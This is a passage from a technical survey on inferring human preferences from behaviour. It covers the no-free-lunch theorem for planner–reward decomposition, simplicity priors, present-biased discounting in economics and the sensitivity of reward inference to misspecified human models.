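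The choice of language matters because someone could design one in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if these operations never add more than $c$ bits, but they leave it to intuition how small $c$ has to be. If two explanations differ by $c$ bits, their prior probabilities differ by a factor of about $2^c$, which is 8 for 3 bits and about a million for 20. The NIPS reviewer who saw little new in the bound on the largest possible loss also asked for an upper limit on the constant in an earlier draft, because the draft's results meant little if the constant was large.

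Armstrong and Mindermann first support the conjecture by pointing to how complicated human error is. In one experiment they cite, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable planner has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values. Finally, philosophers and economists have long tried to derive people's preferences from their behaviour, and have not found a simple method.

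### Is the reasonable pair really more complicated?

None of these three arguments shows what the conjecture requires. Human error may make the reasonable pair very complicated, but it makes human behaviour complicated too. The conjecture depends on whether there is a shorter way to produce the same behaviour. Suppose the shortest program for the cyclist's policy works by applying her real planner to her real reward. Every degenerate pair is built from the policy, so it has to contain that program, plus extra instructions that make it slightly longer than the reasonable pair. A search that started from the shortest programs would then find the reasonable pair first, which is consistent with Proposition 7.

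The second argument depends on the assumption that a planner-reward pair must be more complex than the policy because it contains more information. But the shortest description of a list of the first million square numbers is a short program that prints them, even though the program contains a formula that the list doesn't state. The third argument, about the lack of success so far, also applies to physics, which has no complete theory either.

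The argument may also prove too much, because the same reasoning applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, much as we explain behavior by applying a planner to a reward. Degenerate explanations exist here too. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws could list every event, or the initial conditions could contain the whole history and the laws could do nothing. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, both are at most a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation. Most people would not conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless for finding laws of nature.

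The first of two main replies is that a reasonable pair produces a policy and also determines how much reward the person loses through error in every situation. This table of errors is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the loss is the same in every state, but enormous for a real person. A reasonable pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and the table. If no short calculation leads from the policy to the table, the pair has to be longer than the policy. The earlier draft assumed that no such calculation exists. The same reviewer at NIPS first called this assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

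But the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the table, for instance if it simulates how the person plans. The number of extra bits needed to identify the right table depends on how many programs of about that length produce the same behaviour. If there is only one, no extra bits are needed, but if there are a thousand and they imply different tables, it takes about 10 bits to pick out the right one. Nobody knows how many such programs there are for a human being's behaviour.

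The second reply is that this ambiguity matters less in physics. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two theories of gravity that make the same predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used for predictions. The pairs $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ also make the same predictions, but an assistant that maximises the inferred reward would do opposite things depending on which pair it inferred. Physicists can also watch the same laws act on many initial conditions, while an observer of one person sees the planner act on only one reward.

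Physicists sometimes need the right division between laws and initial conditions, for example to work out what would have happened if someone had published the launch codes for nuclear missiles. If the law simply lists every event, changing the initial conditions doesn't change what happens afterward, so publishing the codes appears harmless. For questions like this, the analogy with preferences is closer than the second reply implies.

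The argument shows that simplicity doesn't clearly rule out the degenerate pairs, but not that they are simpler than the reasonable one. Proposition 8 is better supported because it doesn't need the conjecture. Even so, a difference of a few bits could decide which reward the assistant pursues. If the two negations add 4 bits, the prior favours the true pair over its reverse by 16 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, the average reward is $\frac{16}{17}R-\frac{1}{17}R=\frac{15}{17}R$, and an assistant that maximises it does what the person wants. But in a language where minimising is the basic operation and maximising takes extra instructions, the same calculation could favour the reverse, and we can't tell from the person's behaviour which language to use.

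The shortest description of a human may also consist of many interacting parts, with no planner or reward among them. Someone would then have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct, and no measure of complexity could determine the answer.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, and a mind has to make decisions quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also consider measures that penalise running time. The planner that always returns $\pi$ is hardly affected, because it runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner seems slower, since it has to check the reward of every action, and each check involves running the policy again. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this slowdown by giving the planner access to the reward's program. If the planner detects that the reward is just "1 for following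 $\pi$", it can run $\pi$ once and return the answer.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has at least one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but a hybrid that uses the first pair in some states and the second in the rest can still meet this requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that there is no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler than such a hybrid, not that the hybrid is the simplest pair left.

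### Six explanations of one bid

A later post, *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, gives a small example in which several explanations of a person's behavior are plausible. The person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The person bids €50 for sweet chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For sour chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20.

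Six combinations of biases and preferences produce exactly these bids. Anchoring moves a bid by €10 towards the number the person has just heard. A second bias adds €10 when the chocolate is described with the pleasant word "sweet" and subtracts €10 when it is described as "sour". Either effect could instead be a real preference. The person may enjoy naming a price close to the number they just heard, or the description may change how much they enjoy the chocolate.

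| Biases | Value of milk and dark chocolate | Other things the person enjoys |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | €40 and €30 | None |
| None | €40 and €30 | Matching the number |
| Anchoring and wording | €30 and €40 | None |
| Wording | €30 and €40 | Matching the number |
| Anchoring | €30 and €40 | The description |
| None | €30 and €40 | Matching the number and the description |

If all six are equally likely, identifying the right one takes another $\log_2 6\approx2.6$ bits of information. Without them, a friend buying the person a present doesn't know which chocolate to choose.

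More experiments may not settle the question, because a further preference can explain the new results too. For example, the auctioneer could let the person choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching it would choose 0, to enjoy naming a low price. Someone with an anchoring bias might choose their own valuation to cancel the bias, or pick a number at random if they didn't know about the bias. But a person who chooses their own valuation might instead enjoy stating it whenever someone asks for a number.

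The post argues that this last explanation sounds contrived only because readers already assume a great deal about people, for instance that they want money and don't much care about arbitrary numbers. These assumptions are true, but a learner can't get them from the bids.

### Looking inside the demonstrator

The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence about how the demonstrator decides might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker between Alice and Bob in which Alice has to call or fold. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants to win money, she has concluded from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win, she has concluded from his confidence that he probably does. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives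 of each other.

If Alice is a computer program, an observer can distinguish the two motives by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This works provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance. The parts of a human brain have no labels, so an observer would first have to find out what they represent.

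Sometimes even an agent's complete program doesn't determine what it wants. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one of two buttons and change to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch. The agent may want to press the first button and malfunction whenever it presses the second. It may want to press the second and malfunction whenever it presses the first, or it may want to press whichever button it is pressing.

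Adverts raise the same problem with people. A person's full policy includes what they do after seeing a manipulative advert. The advert may have given them a new desire, which they satisfy by buying the product, or it may have made them act against desires that haven't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann propose counting an influence as manipulation if it leads a person to act in ways that lose a lot of reward, as measured by their own reward function. The advert does no harm under the first explanation and may do a lot under the second, but both explanations fit everything the person buys.

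### What a learner has to assume

Inferring the reward requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. These assumptions cannot be learned from observed behaviour, however much of it is available. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the reward.

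One candidate assumption is that people are close to optimal. This rules out the sign-reversed pair, because someone who minimises their reward is as far from optimal as possible. Shah and colleagues build the assumption into an algorithm that learns the reward and planner together while keeping the planner near optimal. But it doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for every action the person takes and 0 for the rest. The observed policy is perfectly optimal under that reward, so the learner could infer that the cyclist wants to be late. The learner therefore also needs an assumption about rewards, such as that they depend only on the state. In Shah and colleagues' grid tasks, rewards are attached to the places the agent can visit, so the learner can't explain behaviour by assigning a reward to each move.

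The learner could instead observe some people whose rewards it already knows, learn how behaviour depends on the reward, and apply this to new people. If every planner were equally likely, this wouldn't help much. In the example with 64 planners, suppose the learner sees what the demonstrator does under the first reward. Sixteen planners remain, and they split evenly among the possible behaviours under each of the other two rewards, so the learner can't use later behaviour to distinguish those two. Known rewards help with unfamiliar ones only if the learner assumes that planners treat similar rewards in similar ways.

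Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce new behaviour. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the planner's biases.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. Each training example pairs behaviour with the reward behind it. On Shah and colleagues' grid tasks, this approach recovered nearly all the available reward for every kind of biased demonstrator, so at least some of the earlier difficulty came from the earlier method rather than the problem itself.

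They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. On a scale where 0 is no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 is the goal itself, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 on average. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and the methods that imitated the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

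The good results needed a lot of labelled data. With demonstrators who circled the wrong place, the network scored 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 rewarded states each, but 0.02 after training on 80 tasks with 100 states each.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the network's answer approaches the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. No method can achieve a higher expected return from the same observed behaviour. The proof requires the new demonstrators to come from the same population as the training examples, and the average reward to change continuously with behaviour. The average can still be useless for a particular person. For example, if half of the people who behave in some way want $R$ and half want $-R$, the average is zero.

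In these experiments a simulator supplied the true rewards. When the demonstrators are people, someone has to label their rewards, and deciding that a late cyclist really wanted to be on time is a normative assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating the rewards from people's stated preferences or facial expressions, which requires assumptions about how honestly and accurately people express what they want.

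### How people read each other

People routinely infer what others want from flawed behaviour, although the theorem rules out doing this from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work, because they know that people often do, and not that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people had little trouble allowing for each other's mistakes.

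Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. The post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes these assumptions as a more general version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The more general stance also allows the agent to be bad at getting what it wants.

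People may also reason from their own case. Each of us knows something about our own wants and how we act on them, which gives us a few labelled examples. Applying these to others requires assuming that they plan, and make planning mistakes, much as we do. That assumption is easier to make about a fellow student than about an animal or a machine.

People find this easy, but that doesn't mean anyone can write down how they do it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to other social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to program. A learner could perhaps copy people's judgements without understanding them, but the judgements don't always agree. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, different people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.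 A learner that took its normative assumptions from these people would have learned different ones before and after the argument.

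## Does a limited model of human error restore identifiability?

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a demonstrator's behaviour gives no evidence about its reward if its planner could be anything. When the observer knows the planner exactly and it is a standard noisy one, the behaviour is enough to rank every policy in the same environment. Most applied researchers work between these extremes. They assume a planner with a few unknown parameters, such as how often the demonstrator makes mistakes or how much it discounts future rewards, and estimate these together with the reward.

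### Unknown noise

The most harmless unknown is $\beta$, the strength of the demonstrator's preference for better actions. An observer who guesses it wrongly still gets the right reward up to a positive scale factor. Skalse and Abate prove that for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, a wrong $\beta$ is the only mistake about the planner that always preserves the ranking of policies. This holds even if $\beta$ depends on the reward, for example because people take more care when more is at stake.

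The units matter when an observer wants to compare the reward with a cost in money, and the observer can work them out from how choices respond to a price. If a €1 rise in the tram fare halves the cyclist's odds of taking the tram, then €1 is worth $\log 2\approx0.69$ on the scale where $\beta=1$, provided that her reward falls linearly with the fare.

Noise that varies from state to state causes worse errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the cyclist is Boltzmann-rational and a wrong turn lowers her reward by 2 at any time of day, but she is tired in the evening, so $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5. An observer who assumes that $\beta$ is always 1 will infer that a wrong turn lowers her reward by 2 in the morning and only 1 in the evening. This observer would prefer a navigation app that errs on 15% of evenings to one that errs on 10% of mornings, although the first lowers her reward by an average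 of 0.3 a day and the second by 0.2.

The observer still knows which turn is best. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leads to the right optimal policies exactly when the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A tired cyclist meets this condition, but a soft-optimal one may not. In the two-bridge example, the north bridge leads to two good paths, and the south bridge leads to one good path and one terrible one. If the good southern path is better than the northern ones by 0.3, the best route is south, but a soft-optimal cyclist goes north on 59% of mornings because she gets a bonus for mixing the two northern paths. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will wrongly recommend the north bridge.

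Assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator is more fragile still. Skalse and Abate find no error about the planner that this assumption tolerates.

### Unknown patience

Magnac and Thesmar's theorem implies that an observer can't infer the discount factor from behaviour alone, because for every discount factor some reward fits the behaviour. They proposed exclusion restrictions as a solution, and economists have used variants since. The observer looks for something that changes an action's later consequences but not its immediate reward. If the demonstrator's choices respond to it, the demonstrator must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

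For example, suppose the cyclist can have her bicycle serviced today, and tomorrow she will either ride or stay at home. The forecast is always right. Let $\lambda=1$, and let skipping the service and staying at home both always have a reward of 0. If it rains and she has skipped the service, she stays at home half the time. Otherwise she stays at home 10% of the time.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the value of a final day is minus the logarithm of the probability of the option with reward 0. A rainy day is therefore worth 2.30 with a serviced bicycle and 0.69 without, so the service adds 1.61 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Now suppose she has the bicycle serviced on 20% of days with a dry forecast and 50% of days with a wet one. The log-odds rise by 1.39. The service costs the same under both forecasts, so the whole rise must come from tomorrow:

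$$\gamma\times1.61=1.39,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma\approx0.86 .$$

This calculation assumes that a trip to the workshop is no more unpleasant when rain is on the way, and that staying at home has the same reward whatever the weather and the state of the bicycle. Her choices can't establish either assumption.

With more days, the equation contains higher powers of $\gamma$ and may have several solutions. In *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), Abbring and Daljord show that such restrictions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set of values. Their later paper with Iskhakov shows that, for tasks without a deadline, the number of possible values is at most the number of states, unless the equation holds for every discount factor.

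### Present bias

Many people are impatient about today but patient about the distant future. They prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. A single discount factor can't produce both preferences if an apple is always worth the same. Economists therefore often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies everything after today by an extra factor $b$ between 0 and 1:

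$$r_0+b\,(\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\gamma^3r_3+\dots).$$

With $b=0.4$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 of an apple today. If the choice is instead between one apple in a year and two apples a day later, both options are multiplied by $b$, so the two apples are worth more.

Such people's choices also depend on how well they predict their own impatience. A sophisticated person knows that they will be just as impatient tomorrow, while a naive one expects to have $b=1$ from tomorrow on. A partially naive person expects a value between their true $b$ and 1, which adds a third unknown number.

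In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2010) estimated all three numbers from American women's decisions about mammograms. They used 12,307 observations of 7,021 women aged 51 to 64, about a quarter of whom had not had the test. One of their exclusion restrictions was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. This helps predict the woman's own health, but shouldn't affect how unpleasant a mammogram is today. They estimated that $b$ was about 0.72 and that the women expected it to be about 0.99 in future, which suggests that the women were present-biased and almost completely naive about it.

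The restriction may not hold, because a woman whose mother died young may find the test more frightening. The method would then mistake some of her fear for impatience or patience. The estimates may also be imprecise. When Fang and Wang tested their preferred method on simulated data with a true $b$ of 0.6, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with 240,000 observations and 0.16 with 12,500. The mammogram sample is about as large as the smaller of these, although they simulated a different decision.

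### The dispute over "generic"

In the version published in the *International Economic Review*, Fang and Wang (2015) added the stronger claim that, with enough exclusion restrictions, the rewards and all three discounting parameters are "generically identified". By this they meant identified for almost all data sets that the model generates.

Fang and Wang counted equations in their proof. Each choice frequency gives one equation, and so does each exclusion restriction, so with enough restrictions there are more equations than unknowns. The transversality theorem then implies, under a technical condition, that for almost every data set no values of the unknowns satisfy all the equations. The true values must satisfy them because they produced the data, so Fang and Wang concluded that the true values are the only solution.

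Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, reply that the last step doesn't follow. If the equations outnumber the unknowns in this way, the data sets that the model can produce have measure zero among all conceivable data sets. A statement can therefore be true of almost all data sets and still be false for every data set that the model can produce.

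They give two small models to show this. In one, an unknown $a$ produces two measurements, both equal to $a$, so the data always determine it. In the other, two unknowns produce three measurements, all equal to $a_1+a_2$, so the data never determine either unknown. Both models are generically identified under Fang and Wang's definition, because neither can produce unequal measurements, and almost all pairs and triples of numbers contain unequal ones. The definition therefore can't distinguish a model that is identified everywhere from one that is identified nowhere.

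The same mistake is possible with state-only rewards. Almost no policy fits a state-only reward exactly, so a theorem about almost all policies could exclude every policy that does. The earlier result on state-only rewards avoids this problem because it measures volume over environments and covers every state-only reward in each environment that meets its condition.

Abbring and Daljord note that it is more usual to measure volume over the unknowns. Another of their examples shows that this choice can reverse the answer. Let an unknown $\theta$ determine a choice probability that is 0 when $\theta$ is below 0, 1 when $\theta$ is above 1, and equal to $\theta$ in between. Every probability except 0 and 1 determines $\theta$, so $\theta$ is identified for almost all probabilities. But most values of $\theta$ lie outside the range from 0 to 1, where the probability shows only whether $\theta$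 is below 0 or above 1. The same reversal occurs with an optimal demonstrator, because almost all rewards lead to the few deterministic policies.

They also warn that a small set of exceptions to a generic result may include the cases people care about. For example, in a standard model of how prices depend on a product's features, the generic result does not cover the linear-quadratic version, which most applied work uses.

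None of this proves that the mammogram model is unidentifiable. Abbring and Daljord regard the question as open for people who are partially naive.

### A few candidates, hard to tell apart

For sophisticated people, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) gives a positive result by turning each exclusion restriction into a polynomial equation in $b$ and $\gamma$. Two such equations have finitely many solutions unless they share a factor, and a researcher can check from the data whether they do. In a task without a deadline, the number of solutions is at most the square of the number of states.

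The bicycle service example shows why two days aren't enough to separate $b$ from $\gamma$. The weight on tomorrow is $b\gamma$, so the observer learns only that $b\gamma = 0.86$. The cyclist may have $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.86$, or $b=0.87$ and $\gamma=0.99$. A third day can separate the two numbers, because the weight on the day after tomorrow is $b\gamma^2$, and dividing it by the weight on tomorrow gives $\gamma$.

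In practice the separation is weak. Abbring and colleagues find that $b$ and $\gamma$ play almost interchangeable roles in the equations, so economists can estimate the product precisely but not the two factors. They applied the method to households buying margarine, where the price of a rival brand may affect future purchases but not today's enjoyment of the chosen one. The model had 120 states, so two restrictions alone could leave as many as 14,400 pairs of values. It offered 3,400 restrictions, and they still describe the two factors as hard to estimate separately. (They have withheld the estimates because they no longer have access to the data.)

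They advise looking for direct signs of present bias, such as someone paying to lock up their savings. That person gains nothing today and will have fewer options later, which makes sense if they expect to be tempted. Other economists use different features of the choice. Schiraldi and Levy, in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that discounting can be identified exactly, under mild conditions, when past choices affect today's options or preferences. Wang (2021), in *Identification of hyperbolic discount factor in dynamic discrete choice model*, finds that the problem becomes much simpler when several available actions end the task.

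### Knowing the bias is not enough

Even an observer who knows $b$ and $\gamma$ exactly may not know what is good for the demonstrator. Abbring and colleagues prove that, once the discounting is fixed, the rewards for the reference option uniquely determine the rewards for the others. That leaves one free number per state, as many as for a soft-optimal demonstrator without present bias. The derivation below starts from their equations but isn't one of their theorems. It shows that, with present bias, these free numbers can affect conclusions about what is good for the demonstrator, which they don't without it.

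For a sophisticated demonstrator, a change to the reward preserves its behaviour if it has the form

$$w(s)-(1-b)\gamma\,\bar w(s)-b\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s'),$$

where $w$ is any function of the state and $\bar w(s)$ is its average over the next state when the demonstrator chooses as usual. With $b=1$ this is averaged potential shaping, which never changes the ranking of policies in the observed environment. With $b<1$ it usually does.

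With $\gamma=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, a flat reward fits the agent that stays and switches equally often in both rooms. The reward in this table, which comes from setting $w$ to 10 in A and 0 in B, also fits.

| Room | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25 | 7.75 |
| B | −2.25 | −6.75 |

Leaving A gives the agent 4.5 more immediate reward than staying. Starting tomorrow in B is worse than starting in A by 10, but the agent counts this loss as only $0.5\times0.9\times10=4.5$. The gain and loss are equal, so it leaves half the time. By its long-run preferences, which leave out $b$, it should never leave, since staying in A forever is worth 32.5 in total and its usual behaviour is worth 10. An assistant that looked after the agent's long-run interests would therefore keep it in A. But the same table with the rooms swapped fits the agent's behaviour just as well, and an assistant using that table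 would keep it in B.

The same problem arises beyond the two-room example. In almost every environment, only constant functions have the same expected value at the next state under every action, so only a constant $w$ leaves the long-run ranking of policies unchanged. Adding or subtracting a very large multiple of any other change gives two rewards that both fit but rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

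Fixing the reward of one action in each state is therefore no longer a harmless convention, even for planning in the environment where the observer collected the data. An economist who sets the reward for staying to 0 in both rooms will infer that the agent has no self-control problem.

### Experiments with the right and the wrong bias

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases and tried to infer their rewards. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's summary of this work, an observer who knows the type of bias can learn more from a biased demonstrator than from an optimal one.

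In the two-room example, a patient soft-optimal agent with $\gamma=0.9$ behaves the same way under the flat reward and the one that adds 10 for leaving A. A completely short-sighted agent behaves differently under the two, so an observer can tell which reward it has. Conversely, adding 100 to the reward for both actions in A changes nothing for the short-sighted agent, but makes the patient one try to stay there. Each agent's behavior leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, so which agent is more useful to observe depends on which rewards the observer considers plausible.

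Chan and colleagues found that reward inference in random environments was far worse when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it used the true planner, which includes the human's bias. In a driving task, assuming Boltzmann rationality also led to bad inferences about a short-sighted driver.

In many cases, however, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough for the observer to do much better than it did by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Allowing for short-sightedness helped even when the observer assumed the wrong kind. This is encouraging for models with a few unknown parameters, since psychologists are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than exactly how short-sighted they are.

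### Does a slightly wrong planner give a badly wrong reward?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one theorem suggesting that they can cause large errors and another suggesting that the errors stay small.

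When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, even a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a badly wrong reward. For any recorded data and any assumed planner, there is a true planner that differs from the assumed one by an arbitrarily small amount, for every reward and in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction starts with the recorded angles, say 12.37 and 8.02 degrees, and a reward far from the one the observer will infer. It then makes the demonstrator especially likely, under that reward, to choose exactly those angles. These peaks in probability can be so narrow that they hardly affect the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but they make the recorded angles its most likely choices.

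Hong and colleagues think that this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the demonstrator's quirks have to match the recording to the last decimal place. Their second theorem excludes such cases. It describes the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$ and requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards in $\theta$ by at least some amount $c>0$. On average over data sets, the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ then satisfy

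$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D .$$

$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities to the assumed ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With two options, if the true probability of choosing one of them is 50% and the assumed probability is 57%, $D$ is about 0.01.

The bound is tighter when $c$ is larger. For the cyclist with two routes, let $\theta$ be the difference between their rewards and $p$ the probability that she takes the river. The curvature is $p(1-p)$. If $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.2, and a $D$ of 0.01 limits the typical error in $\theta$ to 0.32. If $\theta$ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.7. A demonstrator who rarely errs gives weak evidence about how strong their preferences are, so a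 small error in the planner can cause a larger error in $\theta$.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is identifiable, which Hong and colleagues treat as a separate issue. If every state and action can have its own reward, the reward can change in $n$ directions without affecting behaviour. The curvature in those directions is zero, so no positive $c$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

Their experiments cover only the identifiable case, with a single unknown number in each. In three grid worlds, the number was the value of a goal beyond dangerous lava, with a safer stopping point worth 1 on the way. Moves went wrong 30% of the time, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the number was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators either misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every case,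 the inferred number became more accurate as the assumed planner came closer to the true one.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players' pooled play and treated this model, rather than the players themselves, as the true planner. They then tried a series of assumed planners between near-perfect play and the imitation. The closer the assumed planner was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

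### The same small error, with more rewards to choose from

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about discounting. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward may be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. This distance measures how differently two rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result holds for all three standard planners in any environment where actions affect the next state. An error about the transition probabilities has the same effect.

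Suppose a soft-optimal agent in the two rooms plans with a discount factor of 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The agent chooses evenly if its reward adds 10 for leaving A, and also if it has the mirror image of that reward. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it infers the same reward. But the two true rewards are at distance 1 from each other for planning with a discount factor of 0.89, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

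Hong and colleagues instead bound $D$ by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, so a small enough error is safe. The results don't conflict, because the bound on the reward's error applies only when different rewards in the family the observer considers produce different behaviour. A family with one unknown number, such as the value of a goal, needn't contain both the reward that adds 10 and its mirror image. The guarantee is also loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a $D$ of up to 7.3, compared with 0.01 in the example above.

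### Demonstrators who hardly care, and demonstrators who hardly err

Another result of Skalse and Abate doesn't depend on discounting or on the environment. They prove that a small change in the demonstrator's policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward unless distant rewards always produce clearly different policies. No planner whose policy depends continuously on the reward meets this condition if we measure the distance between rewards with STARC and the distance between policies with an ordinary metric.

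For example, a soft-optimal cyclist choosing between two routes, with rewards of 0.01 for the river and 0 for the road, takes the river on 50.25% of mornings. If the rewards are swapped, she takes it on 49.75%. The two reward functions are exact opposites, so their STARC distance is 1, but it would take about 40,000 mornings of observation, or 110 years, for the predicted frequencies to be two standard errors apart.

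All the counterexamples in the proof lie near a reward of zero, under which every policy is equally good. Skalse and Abate consider it unlikely that a real agent would have such a reward or that an algorithm would output one, and they suggest requiring rewards to have a minimum size. This size has to be measured after removing potential shaping, because the reward that adds 10 for leaving A has large entries but still makes all policies equally good in its own environment.

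Requiring rewards to have a minimum size prevents tiny errors from causing complete reversals, but rewards can also be too large. With rewards of either (20, 10, 0) or (20, 0, 10) for river, road and tram, the cyclist takes the river on all but one morning in 22,000. The two policies are almost identical, but the STARC distance between the rewards is 0.5. As with an optimal demonstrator, the observer can at least tell that the river is best, and goes wrong only when the river floods and the choice is between road and tram.

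Between these extremes, small errors in the policy need not cause large errors in the reward. An elementary argument, not taken from their paper, shows this for a soft-optimal demonstrator in a known environment. Once potential shaping and successor redistribution are removed from every reward, the rewards whose remaining size lies between two fixed positive limits form a closed and bounded set. Different rewards in this set always produce different policies, so any two that are more than a given STARC distance apart produce policies that differ by at least some fixed positive amount. An observer who knows the limits can therefore make the error in the reward as small as desired by making the error in the policy small enough. The argument doesn't show how small the policy error must be.

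In theory, most rewards are far from the lower limit. With 10 states and 4 actions, the rewards that make all policies equal form a 10-dimensional surface in a 40-dimensional space. For rewards drawn from a smooth distribution, the share within a small distance of that surface is roughly proportional to the 30th power of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the share by a factor of about a billion.

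In some environments, many more rewards lie close to the surface. In the random environment with 900 states, for example, even a strong preference for some states hardly changes what the demonstrator does. An unmodelled habit, such as slightly favouring whichever option is on the left, could easily have a larger effect.
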